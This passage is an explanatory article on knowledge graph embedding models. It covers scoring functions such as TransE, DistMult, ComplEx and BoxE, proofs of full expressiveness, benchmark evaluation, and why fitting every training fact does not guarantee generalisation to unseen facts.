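# Full expressiveness and inductive capacity in embedding models: why fitting any set of facts does not guarantee generalisation

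## Facts, embeddings and scoring functions

An embedding model is a machine-learning model that stores a vector, a list of numbers, for each item in its data and uses those vectors to calculate how plausible a statement about the items is. Some embedding models are fully expressive, which roughly means that however statements are divided into true and false, some choice of vectors separates the two without error. A fully expressive model can still be bad at predicting facts that are missing from its data. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) warned in *BoxE* that such a model may only memorise its training facts, while a model that is not fully expressive may fail to fit even those.

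Most of the research concerns knowledge graphs, and the terms are easiest to explain there.

### A family as a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities by a named relation. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. A fact is written r(h, t), where r is the relation, h the head and t the tail, so parent(Carl, Ann) means that Carl is a parent of Ann. In a family of four, Carl has two daughters, Ann and Bea, and Ann has a son, Dan. With the relations parent, sister and grandfather, six facts are true of this family: parent(Carl, Ann), parent(Carl, Bea), parent(Ann, Dan), sister(Ann, Bea), sister(Bea, Ann) and grandfather(Carl, Dan).

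Suppose that whoever built the graph entered four of the six facts and left out parent(Carl, Bea) and grandfather(Carl, Dan). The graph would have fewer edges, but nothing in it would mark the missing facts. Large graphs have many such gaps. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 71% of the people in Freebase, a general graph built by volunteers, had no place of birth, even though the schema made that entry mandatory.

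Link prediction, also called knowledge graph completion, is the task of inferring missing facts from known ones. Usually the model is given a query with one blank, such as grandfather(?, Dan), and ranks every entity as a candidate answer. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a use in materials science, where the model ranks possible new applications for a known material when the application is left blank, and candidate materials for an application such as thermoelectrics when the material is left blank.

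A person would fill Dan's blank using the rule that a man who is a parent of someone's parent is that person's grandfather. Logic-based software can do the same if it has the rule, but many knowledge graphs contain only facts, as Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, so someone has to write the rules by hand or extract them from the data. Embedding models don't use explicit rules, and any regularity they pick up is stored in the numbers they learn.

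To see what those numbers have to reproduce, write the family as a table of true (1) and false (0) entries, with one square matrix per relation, heads in the rows and tails in the columns. The matrix for parent is:

| parent | Carl | Ann | Bea | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carl** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Ann** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Bea** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dan** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix for sister has a 1 at (Ann, Bea) and another at (Bea, Ann), and the matrix for grandfather has a single 1 at (Carl, Dan). The three matrices have 48 cells in total. A labelling assigns true or false to each possible fact in a set. There are 2⁴⁸ possible labellings of 48 cells, about 281 trillion, and one of them describes this family.

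An embedding model replaces the table with far fewer numbers. FB15k-237, a benchmark drawn from Freebase, has 14,541 entities and 237 relations, so its table has about 50 billion cells, and it lists some 310,000 true facts. A simple embedding model with 200 numbers per entity can score all those cells with about three million parameters. The model uses Ann's one vector to score every cell that involves her, so a training step that raises the score of one fact about her also shifts the scores of the others. According to Nickel and colleagues, information spreads from one fact to another through this sharing.

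### Six scoring functions

The scoring function turns the vectors of h, r and t into one number, which is higher for more plausible facts. In the table below, h, r and t stand for vectors with d coordinates, where d is the embedding dimension. Σ adds up over the coordinates, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

| Model | Score of r(h, t) | Geometry |
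|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ | The relation shifts the head by a fixed vector; the closer it lands to the tail, the higher the score. |
| RotatE | −‖h ∘ r − t‖, with complex numbers, each rᵢ of size 1 | The relation turns each coordinate of the head through a fixed angle. |
| DistMult | Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ | The relation gives each coordinate a weight in the comparison of head and tail. |
| ComplEx | real part of Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ | The same product with complex numbers; t̄ᵢ is tᵢ with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. |
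| CP | Σ hᵢ rᵢ t′ᵢ | The same product as in DistMult, but each entity has one vector as head and a separate one, t′, as tail. |
| RESCAL | Σ hᵢ Wᵢⱼ tⱼ | The relation is a d × d matrix W, with a weight for every pairing of a head coordinate and a tail coordinate. |

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced TransE in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, with family trees and other hierarchies in mind. If a tree is drawn with each generation on its own line, the step from parent to child is the same downward shift everywhere. In *RotatE*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) replaced the shift with a rotation, using the fact that multiplying a complex number by another of size 1 turns it about the origin.

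A DistMult score is quick to work out by hand. Let d = 2 and choose the vectors Carl = (1, 2), Ann = (2, 1), Bea = (2, 0), Dan = (2, −1) and parent = (0.5, 1). Then

parent(Carl, Ann) = 1 × 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 3.

Trouillon and colleagues convert a score x into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The score of 3 for parent(Carl, Ann) becomes 0.95, the score of 1 for parent(Ann, Dan) becomes 0.73, and the score of −1 for parent(Carl, Dan) becomes 0.27. All three probabilities are on the correct side of 0.5. But parent(Ann, Carl) also scores 3, because the order of the factors in a product makes no difference, and Ann is not Carl's parent. No other choice of vectors would help, because DistMult always gives r(h, t) and r(t, h) the same score.

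ComplEx removes this symmetry by reversing the sign of the imaginary part of the tail. With d = 1, h = 1, r = i and t = i, the score is the real part of 1 × i × (−i), which is 1. Exchanging head and tail gives the real part of i × i × 1, which is −1. RESCAL's relation matrix also allows the score to change when head and tail are exchanged. Nickel and colleagues illustrate this with the actor Alec Guinness, whose vector (0.9, 0.2) represents a good actor, and the Academy Award, whose vector (0.2, 0.8) represents a prestigious prize. The relation "received award" has the matrix with rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1), where the large entry pairs good actors with prestigious prizes. "Guinness received the Academy Award" then scores 0.69, and "the Academy Award received Guinness" scores 0.14.

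That flexibility requires more parameters, because a relation takes d² numbers in RESCAL and d in TransE or DistMult. On FB15k, the larger benchmark from which FB15k-237 derives, Bordes and colleagues counted 87.8 million parameters for RESCAL and 0.81 million for TransE, partly because RESCAL needed a larger dimension to do well. CP uses few parameters, but it doesn't link an entity's head and tail vectors, so updating Ann's head vector in training leaves her tail vector unchanged. Trouillon and colleagues expected CP to generalise worse for this reason.

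*Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) sorts such models into a geometric family, which measures a distance after moving the head (TransE, RotatE), and a tensor-factorisation family, which multiplies embeddings (DistMult, ComplEx, RESCAL; CP belongs here too). Models in the second family share a form that matters for their limits. DistMult, for example, can first multiply Carl's vector by that of parent, which gives the query vector (0.5, 2), and then take its dot product with each candidate's vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) shows that all the multiplicative models work this way, as do most models that compute the query vector with a neural network. It gives the number of candidates in industrial graphs as 10⁵ to 10⁹ and the embedding dimension as 10² to 10⁴.

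### Training and testing

Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them in small steps. The data contain only facts that the graph's builders took to be true, so researchers have to make false ones. They usually do this by negative sampling, which replaces the head or tail of a true fact with a randomly drawn entity. For example, parent(Carl, Ann) might become parent(Carl, Dan). Nickel and colleagues prefer these near misses to arbitrary absent facts because they are more plausible. They are most plausible when the replacement comes only from entities that already occur with the same relation. If the graph has no fact about Barack Obama starring in anything, this restriction rules out "Barack Obama starred in Star Trek", which a draw from all entities could produce.

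A loss function then measures how poorly the scores separate the true fact from the corrupted one. In terms of scores, the loss that Bordes and colleagues used for TransE is

max(0, γ − score of the true fact + score of the corrupted fact),

where γ is a margin that the researcher sets. Take γ = 1 and the DistMult vectors above. The true fact parent(Carl, Ann), at 3, beats parent(Carl, Dan), at −1, by more than the margin, so the loss is zero and the vectors stay as they are. Against parent(Carl, Carl), which scores 4.5, the loss is 1 − 3 + 4.5 = 2.5, and the training algorithm nudges the vectors so as to raise the 3 and lower the 4.5. Bordes and colleagues also rescaled every entity vector to length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer. Sun and colleagues kept a fixed margin but placed it inside a logistic loss, and they weighted the corrupted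 facts by their current scores, so that those which the model already scores low count for little.

To test whether the vectors are useful beyond the training facts, researchers hold some facts back. FB15k-237 has 272,115 facts for training, 17,535 for choosing settings such as d (the validation set) and 20,466 for testing. WN18RR, a benchmark built from WordNet, an English dictionary database, has 40,943 entities, 11 relations and 3,134 test facts. The split in the older FB15k was flawed because almost 81% of the test facts followed from a training fact that directly linked the same two entities. Often this was the same statement in reverse, as if the training set had contained "Ann is a child of Carl" and the test set "Carl is a parent of Ann". FB15k-237 leaves out the inverse relations.

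The test ranks the candidate answers to a query. When parent(Carl, Bea) is held out, one query is parent(Carl, ?). With the vectors above, Carl scores 4.5, Ann 3, Bea 1 and Dan −1, so Bea ranks third. But Ann is a correct answer already in the training set, so counting her against the model would be unfair. The filtered ranking, which Bordes and colleagues introduced, removes such known answers, and Bea moves up to second. For the other query, parent(?, Bea), Carl scores 1 and the other three each score 2, so the correct answer ranks last.

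Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all queries, here (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375. A perfect model scores 1. MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. Falling from first to second place lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. Hits@10 is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top ten.

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, trained most of the models above twenty times each with different random starts, which gives an idea of the usual range:

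| Average MRR | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| RotatE | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| DistMult | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| ComplEx | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| RESCAL | 0.50 | 0.36 |

DistMult gives a fact and its reverse the same score, yet it trails ComplEx by only 0.01 on FB15k-237. The small gap is less surprising given that a test query such as parent(Carl, ?) seldom has a candidate that is wrong only in its direction. Méroué and colleagues also found that all twelve systems in their study failed on about a third of the test queries, even with the best run of each. They leave open whether the failures come from the models or from training facts that do not contain the answers.

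### An absent fact is unknown, not false

Negative sampling and ranking both treat a fact that is missing from the data as false, although strictly it is only unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact is false; under the open-world assumption, it may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) illustrates the open-world assumption with the question of whether Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. If the graph lists no composer for the anthem, the proper answer is "maybe", even though the idea seems absurd.

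Treating absent facts as false can directly harm training. Replacing Ann with Bea in parent(Carl, Ann) gives parent(Carl, Bea), which is true but absent from the graph, and is exactly the kind of fact the model should predict. Training then lowers its score. Nickel and colleagues explain that the ranking loss reduces this harm because it requires only that the corrupted fact score lower than the original, not that it be false. A compromise, the local closed-world assumption, counts absent tails as false only where the graph already lists some tail for the same head and relation. This works for place of birth, since everyone has exactly one. It fails for parent, because the graph lists Ann as Carl's child and Bea would therefore count as false.

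In testing, the same confusion makes good predictions look like errors. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, trained a model on FB15k-237 and asked it which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test set listed two, swimming and sailing, and the model ranked both fifth, for an MRR of 0.20. The four answers ranked above them were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, all correct but missing from the data. After Yang and colleagues added the missing sports they found among the model's first thirty answers, six of the eight correct answers ranked first, one third and one fourth, and the MRR rose to 0.82. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that when many true facts are missing, the expected MRR grows only with the logarithm of a model's real strength, and the weaker of two models can score higher.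 A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in MRR is therefore weak evidence that one model generalises better than another.

### Queries and documents, users and items

Document retrieval and recommendation use models of the same form. A retrieval system computes one vector for the query and one for each document, then ranks the documents by dot product. The only relation is "is relevant to", so the true and false entries form a single matrix with queries as rows and documents as columns. In recommendation, the rows are users and the columns are items. Bordes and colleagues listed buying, rating and reviewing a product among the relations that a model like theirs could handle. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) applies the DistMult formula to ratings. The model scores each possible rating, turns the scores into probabilities and predicts the expected value.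 A blank cell is also ambiguous in recommendation, since someone who has not bought a book may dislike it or may never have come across it.

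## What full expressiveness means and how it is proved

A fully expressive model can reproduce any of the 2⁴⁸ labellings of the family in the previous section, including those in which Dan is his own grandfather. Abboud and colleagues give a definition that, with its quantifiers in order, runs as follows:

A model is fully expressive if, for every pair of disjoint sets of facts T and F, some choice of parameters makes it classify every fact in T as true and every fact in F as false.

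The parameters are chosen after the labelling is given, so they can depend on it. No single setting could fit every labelling, because each setting classifies each fact in only one way. The embedding dimension d may also depend on the labelling. This matters little for a fixed list of entities and relations, because the number of labellings is finite and some dimension is large enough for all of them. But larger graphs have more labellings, and the definition allows d to grow with the graph. The definition also requires only that a suitable setting exists, whether or not training would find it.

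The idea of full expressiveness is older than the term. *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization* (Trouillon, Dance and colleagues, 2017) proved that the ComplEx formula can produce any table of scores, given enough coordinates. *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (Wang, Gemulla and Li, 2017) called a class of models universal if it can produce every possible ranking of the entity pairs for each relation, ties included. This is a stronger requirement than separating true facts from false ones, which takes a ranking with only two places. For the weaker requirement, the paper called a model consistent with a table if, within each relation, it ranks all the true facts above all the false ones.

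Later papers credit the term "fully expressive" to Kazemi and Poole (2018), whose *SimplE Embedding for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* defines it using a full assignment of truth values to all possible facts. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding* (2018) restated the definition with two disjoint sets, T of true facts and F of false facts, as Abboud and colleagues did later. The two versions are equivalent. A full assignment is the case in which T and F together cover every possible fact. A modeller can also extend any T and F to a full assignment by calling all remaining facts false, and parameters that fit the full assignment also fit T and F. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) widened the notion to cover general rules as well as facts.

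None of these versions specifies how a model classifies a fact as true. The criterion may be that the fact's score is above zero or some other threshold, or that certain points lie inside certain regions. Bourgaux and colleagues note that a threshold is often hard to fix in advance and that scores are mostly used for ranking. Most of the proofs below don't depend on the criterion, but the one about TransE does.

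### A lookup table made of vectors

The simplest proof gives each true fact its own coordinate. This is easiest in CP, which has separate head and tail vectors for each entity. If the true facts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, fact j is stored as a 1 at coordinate j in the head vector of its head entity, the vector of its relation and the tail vector of its tail entity. All other entries are 0.

Take three facts from the family: parent(Carl, Ann), parent(Ann, Dan) and sister(Ann, Bea). The vectors have three coordinates:

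| | Coordinate 1: parent(Carl, Ann) | Coordinate 2: parent(Ann, Dan) | Coordinate 3: sister(Ann, Bea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl as head | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann as head | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann as tail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bea as tail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan as tail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| parent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sister | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bea and Dan as heads and Carl as tail have only zeros. Two of the resulting CP scores are:

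parent(Ann, Dan) = 0 × 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 × 0 = 1

parent(Ann, Bea) = 0 × 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 × 1 = 0

In the second line Ann and Bea both have a 1 at coordinate 3, but parent has a 0 there. In general, coordinate j adds 1 to a score only if the head, relation and tail all match those of fact j, which means that the fact being scored is fact j. Every true fact therefore scores 1 and every false one scores 0. A threshold of ½ separates them, and the dimension equals the number of true facts.

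*Knowledge Hypergraphs* (Fatemi, Taslakian and colleagues, 2019) gives this construction for facts that link any number of entities, such as the fact that an actress played a character in a film. If the longest facts have α places, each entity needs α numbers per true fact, one for each place it might fill.

Kazemi and Poole used the same idea for SimplE, their repair of CP, which also gives each relation a second vector to represent its inverse. The score of r(h, t) is the average of its CP score and the CP score of the inverse relation with head and tail exchanged, so training on a fact updates both vectors of both entities. For the proof, the inverse vectors can all be 0, which halves the CP score without changing its sign.

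To make true facts score above zero and false ones below, the proof uses one extra coordinate and adds the true facts one at a time. With no true facts, a single coordinate is enough. It is 1 for every entity and −1 for every relation, so every CP score is −1. Each true fact then adds a coordinate that is 0 in all vectors except three. It is 1 for the fact's head and relation, and 1 − q for its tail, where q is the fact's previous, negative score. The new score is q + (1 − q) = 1, and no other score changes. (The printed proof mistakenly has q + 1 in place of 1 − q, which would leave a fact with q = −1 at −1.) The final dimension is the number of true facts plus one.

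A second construction needs fewer dimensions when there are many true facts. It reserves one coordinate for each pair of a head and a relation, so the dimension is |E||R|, the number of entities times the number of relations. The head vector of Carl has a 1 at every coordinate reserved for Carl, and the relation vector of parent has a 1 at every coordinate reserved for parent. Their elementwise product is 0 everywhere except at the coordinate for "Carl, parent". At that coordinate, the tail vector of each entity has a 1 if Carl is its parent and a −1 if he is not. SimplE therefore needs at most the smaller of |E||R| and the number of true facts plus one. For the family of four, with three relations and six true facts, these are 12 and 7, so 7 dimensions are enough.

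### The same table inside RESCAL, TuckER and ComplEx

RESCAL can store the table even more directly. Each entity gets a vector of |E| coordinates, where |E| is the number of entities, with a 1 at its own position and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a relation matrix by two such vectors picks out one cell, so the matrix can simply be the relation's truth table, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Wang and colleagues proved in this way that RESCAL is universal.

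TuckER (Balažević, Allen and Hospedales, 2019) scores a fact using a three-dimensional block of weights, the core tensor, which all entities and relations share. The score is the sum, over all cells of the block, of the cell's weight times the matching coordinates of the head, relation and tail vectors. If each entity and each relation has a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, the score is the weight in a single cell. The block can then be the truth table for any set of facts, so entity vectors of size |E| and relation vectors of size |R| are enough for full expressiveness. Hogan and colleagues remark that TuckER meets the definition "trivially".

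ComplEx derives an entity's head and tail vectors from the same numbers, so the lookup table doesn't carry over directly, and Trouillon and colleagues used a theorem of linear algebra. Let X be any matrix of real scores for one relation, and form the complex matrix Z = X + iXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged. Write Z* for Z with rows and columns exchanged and the signs of its imaginary parts reversed. Then Z* = Xᵀ − iX = −iZ, and so ZZ* = Z*Z. Matrices with this last property are called normal, and by the spectral theorem every normal matrix is a product EWE* in which W has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. The entry of EWE* for head h and tail t is

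Σ hᵢ wᵢ t̄ᵢ,

where the rows of E serve as entity vectors and the diagonal of W as the relation vector. That is the ComplEx product, and its real part is the entry of X.

Consider an example with two entities, a and b. Let r(a, b) be the only true fact, with score 1, and let the other three possible facts score −1. After rescaling, the construction gives vectors with one complex coordinate: a = 1, b = −i and r = −1 − i. The product for r(a, b) is 1 × (−1 − i) × i = 1 − i, with real part 1. For r(b, a) it is (−i) × (−1 − i) × 1 = −1 + i, with real part −1. Both r(a, a) and r(b, b) give −1 − i, with real part −1.

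One relation thus needs at most |E| coordinates. For several relations, Trouillon and colleagues gave each its own block of |E| coordinates and set its weights to 0 in the other blocks, for |E||R| coordinates in total. They left open whether |E| coordinates might be enough for all relations together. A parameter count rules this out if the model has to match arbitrary scores, though matching only their signs is a weaker requirement. With ten entities and three relations, there are 300 scores to match, but ten complex coordinates for each entity and relation give only 260 real numbers.

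### BoxE: start with every fact true

BoxE's formula has no products, and its proof runs in the opposite direction. Each entity has a point and a bump, a vector that shifts the point of the other entity in a fact. Each relation has two boxes, one for heads and one for tails. The fact r(h, t) is true if h's point, shifted by t's bump, lies in r's head box, and t's point, shifted by h's bump, lies in r's tail box.

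Abboud and colleagues begin with all points and bumps at 0 and all boxes of side 1 around 0. Every shifted point is then inside every box, so every fact is true. They then make facts false one at a time, using one coordinate for each pair of a relation and a tail.

Suppose parent(Carl, Dan) is the first fact to make false. The change affects only the coordinate for "parent, Dan", where every box spans −0.5 to 0.5.

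1. Raise Carl's bump to 1. As the tail of a fact with Carl as head, Dan now lands at 1, above the top of the tail box, and parent(Carl, Dan) is false.
2. Lower the points of everyone except Dan to −1. When Carl appears as the head with another tail, such as Ann, his bump and this shift cancel, and Ann lands at 0 as before.
3. Widen the head box of parent by 1 on both sides and its tail box by 1 downwards only. The boxes now reach from −1.5 to 1.5 and from −1.5 to 0.5. In parent(Bea, Ann), for example, Ann lands at −1, which is still inside.
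4. Widen the boxes of all other relations by 1 on both sides, so that sister(Carl, Dan) and the rest remain true.

The proof works because no step ever raises the top edge of the tail box of parent in the coordinate for "parent, Dan". Any fact with that relation and tail that an earlier step pushed over this edge therefore stays false. Repeating the four steps can produce any labelling, and the dimension is |E||R|. Abboud and colleagues presented BoxE as the first fully expressive model based on translation. *ExpressivE* (2022), which introduced a later geometric model, used the same strategy and needed a further |E||R| coordinates to make facts of the form r(a, a) false, so its bound is still proportional to |E||R|.

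The theorem is about whether facts lie inside boxes, but BoxE ranks facts by a score that adds up distances from the box centres over all coordinates. A fact that lies inside every box, but near many edges, can have a larger total distance than a fact that lies just outside one box. So the theorem doesn't by itself guarantee that the ranking score separates true facts from false ones.

### Why DistMult and TransE are not fully expressive

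A model is not fully expressive if there is even one labelling that it cannot fit at any dimension. DistMult, for example, cannot fit the labelling where T contains only parent(Carl, Ann) and F contains only parent(Ann, Carl). It gives a fact and its reverse the same score, as the previous section showed, so no threshold can separate them. Extra coordinates don't help, since each one adds the same product to both scores.

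In the family example, a symmetric 4 × 4 table has only 10 free cells out of 16, so three relations allow 2³⁰ symmetric labellings out of 2⁴⁸ possible ones, or one in 262,144. DistMult can produce all of these, because any symmetric matrix has a decomposition of the kind it uses, but it can produce no others. It cannot produce the true labelling of the family, since neither parent nor grandfather is symmetric.

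For TransE, Kazemi and Poole treated a fact as true when the head plus the relation exactly equals the tail, h + r = t. They derived three restrictions on what the model can represent. The third is that if one entity has the relation r with every member of a group, any other entity that has r with one member must have it with all of them. Suppose Carl is a parent of Ann and Bea, and Eva is a parent of Ann only. Carl + parent equals both Ann and Bea, so Ann and Bea have the same vector. Eva + parent = Ann then implies Eva + parent = Bea, so the model must also make Eva a parent of Bea. The other two restrictions are that a relation every member of a group has with itself must also be symmetric and transitive within that group.

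Kazemi and Poole proved all this for a wider class of models, in which each relation also has two matrices that transform the head and the tail before the shift. The class includes TransH, TransR and STransE.

The third restriction holds only if the equality must be exact. In practice, a model ranks facts by distance, and a tail that lies close enough counts as a good answer. For example, suppose Ann is at 0 and Bea at 1 on a line, parent is a shift of 10, Carl is at −9.5 and Eva is at −10.5. The shift moves Carl to 0.5, which is 0.5 from both daughters, and Eva to −0.5, which is 0.5 from Ann and 1.5 from Bea. A threshold of 1 therefore classifies all four facts correctly.

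TransE is still not fully expressive, as Wang and colleagues showed. The score of r(a, a) is −‖a + r − a‖ = −‖r‖, which is the same for every entity. So no TransE model, whatever its size or threshold, can make r(a, a) true and r(b, b) false. It therefore can't represent a relation such as "voted for", since some politicians vote for themselves and others don't.

This second argument does not extend to STransE, whose matrices make the score of r(a, a) depend on a. STransE can separate true facts from false ones by distance under any labelling. In one construction, each entity's vector has |E| coordinates, with a 1 at its own position and 0 elsewhere, the shift is 0, and tails are left untransformed. Each relation's head matrix maps head h to its row of the relation's truth table, written with 1 for true and −1 for false and divided by √|E|. That row has length 1, and its squared distance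 from tail t is 2 − 2/√|E| if the fact is true and 2 + 2/√|E| if it is false. So plain TransE fails on either reading, but the negative result for STransE holds only if truth means exact equality.

### How large the dimension has to be

The table gives the dimensions that these proofs need in general and for FB15k-237 (14,541 entities, 237 relations). The last column shows how many numbers a model of that size contains.

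| Model | Sufficient dimension | On FB15k-237 | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | entities × relations | 3,446,217 | 102 billion |
| SimplE | entities × relations, or true facts + 1 if that is smaller | 310,117 | 9 billion |
| TuckER | entities (entity vectors) and relations (relation vectors) | 14,541 and 237 | 50 billion |
| RESCAL | entities | 14,541 | 50 billion |
| BoxE | entities × relations | 3,446,217 | 103 billion |

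The entry for SimplE assumes that the 310,116 facts listed in the benchmark are the only true ones. Each true fact missing from the benchmark would add a coordinate, up to a limit of 3.4 million. Every construction except SimplE's uses at least as many numbers as there are cells in the truth table it reproduces, which is 50 billion. SimplE's uses fewer only because true facts are rare, and it still uses far more than a plain list of the facts, which would have fewer than a million entries at three per fact.

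The small dimensions of TuckER and RESCAL are misleading for the same reason. In both, the truth table is stored in weights that belong to no entity, namely TuckER's core tensor and RESCAL's relation matrices.

For ComplEx and BoxE, the sufficient dimension rises with every addition to the graph. One new entity in FB15k-237 adds 237 coordinates to every vector. These are upper bounds, and other constructions might need fewer coordinates, but not as few as researchers use. Wang and colleagues trained models with 100 or 200 coordinates in their own experiments. They also proved that no multiplicative model with fewer than |E|/32 coordinates, or about 454 on FB15k-237, is universal. A ComplEx or SimplE model with d = 200 counts as a multiplicative model with 400 real coordinates, so it is also below this bound. Badreddine and colleagues raise the requirement to |E| − 1 for a model that must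 be able to rank the candidates in any order.

ComplEx is fully expressive if its number of dimensions, d, can be as large as needed. With d fixed at 200, it cannot fit some labellings of FB15k-237. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding* notes that the number of dimensions determines which graphs a fully expressive model can represent, and that researchers usually treat this number as a setting to tune.

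Few of the researchers who proved these theorems expected models to need such large dimensions. Trouillon and colleagues argued that real graphs should need far fewer than |E||R| coordinates, because the model has to match only the signs of the scores, and because different relations describe the same entities and so can share coordinates that the proof keeps separate. Balažević and colleagues noted that, by their theorem, TuckER can capture all the information in the data, including noise. They prefer a low dimension because it forces a model to learn the structure of the data instead of memorising the data.

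## Why fitting the known facts leaves the unseen ones open

A model that can represent any truth table can represent the correct one and every wrong one that agrees with the training facts. Fitting the training facts perfectly therefore does not constrain the truth values the model assigns to the remaining facts.

1. Suppose that a model is fully expressive. Then for any true facts T and false facts F with no fact in common, some choice of vectors classifies all of them correctly.
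2. Take a training set of this kind and any fact u outside it. T and F still have no fact in common after u joins T, and the same holds if u joins F instead.
3. By step 1, one choice of vectors fits the training set and makes u true, and another fits the training set and makes u false.

The proof does not depend on what the facts mean, how many are in the training set or how anyone finds the vectors. If the two choices need different dimensions, the larger one works for both.

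Consider again the parent relation in the family of four, which has 16 possible facts. Suppose that the training set contains the truth value of 12 of them:

| parent | Carl | Ann | Bea | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carl** | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |
| **Ann** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Bea** | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| **Dan** | ? | 0 | 0 | ? |

The 12 observations reduce the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible tables to 2⁴ = 16, and a fully expressive model can fit each of the 16 without error. One describes the real family, in which Carl is Bea's parent and the other three facts are false. In another, Dan is his own parent. Each open cell is true in eight of the tables and false in the other eight. One table matches the real family in all four open cells, four match in three, six in two, four in one, and one in none. The average is two out of four, the same as tossing a coin for each cell would give.

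Observing more cells does not change this balance. With 15 of the 16 cells observed, two tables remain, and they disagree about the last cell. The lookup table in the previous section fits the training facts perfectly but is useless for predicting unseen ones. It is built from the training facts alone, so it scores parent(Carl, Bea) no higher than parent(Dan, Dan).

By contrast, limited expressiveness can force a model to make a particular prediction about an unseen fact. In CP with a single coordinate, each score is a product of three numbers. If parent(Carl, Ann), parent(Carl, Bea) and parent(Eva, Ann) all score above zero, then parent(Eva, Bea) must too, because its sign is the product of the other three signs. The model has generalised from three facts to a fourth. If Eva is a parent of Ann only, that generalisation is wrong, and training cannot correct it without getting one of the other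 three facts wrong.

### Shattering, VC dimension and no free lunch

Statistical learning theory studies when success on a sample carries over to new cases. A class of models shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some model in the class produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. An embedding model whose embedding dimension is large enough to fit every labelling of a graph's possible facts shatters the set of all those facts, so its VC dimension equals their number, which is 16 for the table above.

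VC dimension matters because of a theorem that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain for non-specialists in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The theorem assumes that the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. If the VC dimension is finite and the training sample is large enough, then with high probability every model in the class has a training error close to its error on new cases. A larger VC dimension requires more training examples.

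For a finite graph the VC dimension is always finite, so the theorem applies, but it guarantees almost nothing for a fully expressive model. If the truth table could be anything, a learner must see 90% of the cells to get its average error down to 5% of all cells, because it can only guess the rest and will get about half of them wrong. The FB15k-237 training set contains only about one true fact for every 184,000 cells.

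The theorem also does not imply that a model with a large VC dimension will generalise badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data. A class without the guarantee may still do well on the sources that occur in practice. They also warn against judging capacity by the number of parameters. The family of curves sin(αx), for example, has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

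The no-free-lunch results apply to all learners, including those that use no embeddings. In the version that Sterkenburg and colleagues cite, every learning algorithm has some source of data on which it will probably have a high error. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook on artint.info, explains the idea in terms of bits. Describing a function takes one bit for each possible case. A training set of n cases fixes n of the bits, and the others can take any value. If all functions are equally likely, the best a learner can do is memorise. In the family example, any rule for filling in the four open cells gets two of them right on average over the 16 tables, so choosing the table that seems most natural does no better on average than choosing the one in which Dan is his own parent.

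Learning is still possible because real graphs are not random tables. They have patterns. For example, nobody is their own parent. To learn from these patterns, a learner needs a preference among the tables that fit the known facts, called an inductive bias, and that preference has to suit the data. The point goes back at least to Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*.

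### What a low dimension guarantees

One such bias is to keep the dimension low. In DistMult, CP or RESCAL with d coordinates, the scores of one relation form a matrix of rank at most d, and low-rank matrices can produce only a small share of all possible patterns of plus and minus signs. In *Generalization Error Bounds for Collaborative Prediction with Low-Rank Matrices*, Srebro, Alon and Jaakkola (2004) used this to bound the generalisation error for recommendation, where each cell of the matrix is a like or a dislike.

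Their proof counts patterns. A matrix of rank k with n rows and m columns is a product of two smaller matrices with k(n + m) numbers between them, and each entry of the product is a polynomial of degree two in those numbers. A theorem on the signs of polynomials then limits the number of sign patterns to (16em/k) raised to the power k(n + m), where e ≈ 2.718. Suppose that the observed set S is a uniformly random selection of cells. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every matrix of rank below k satisfies

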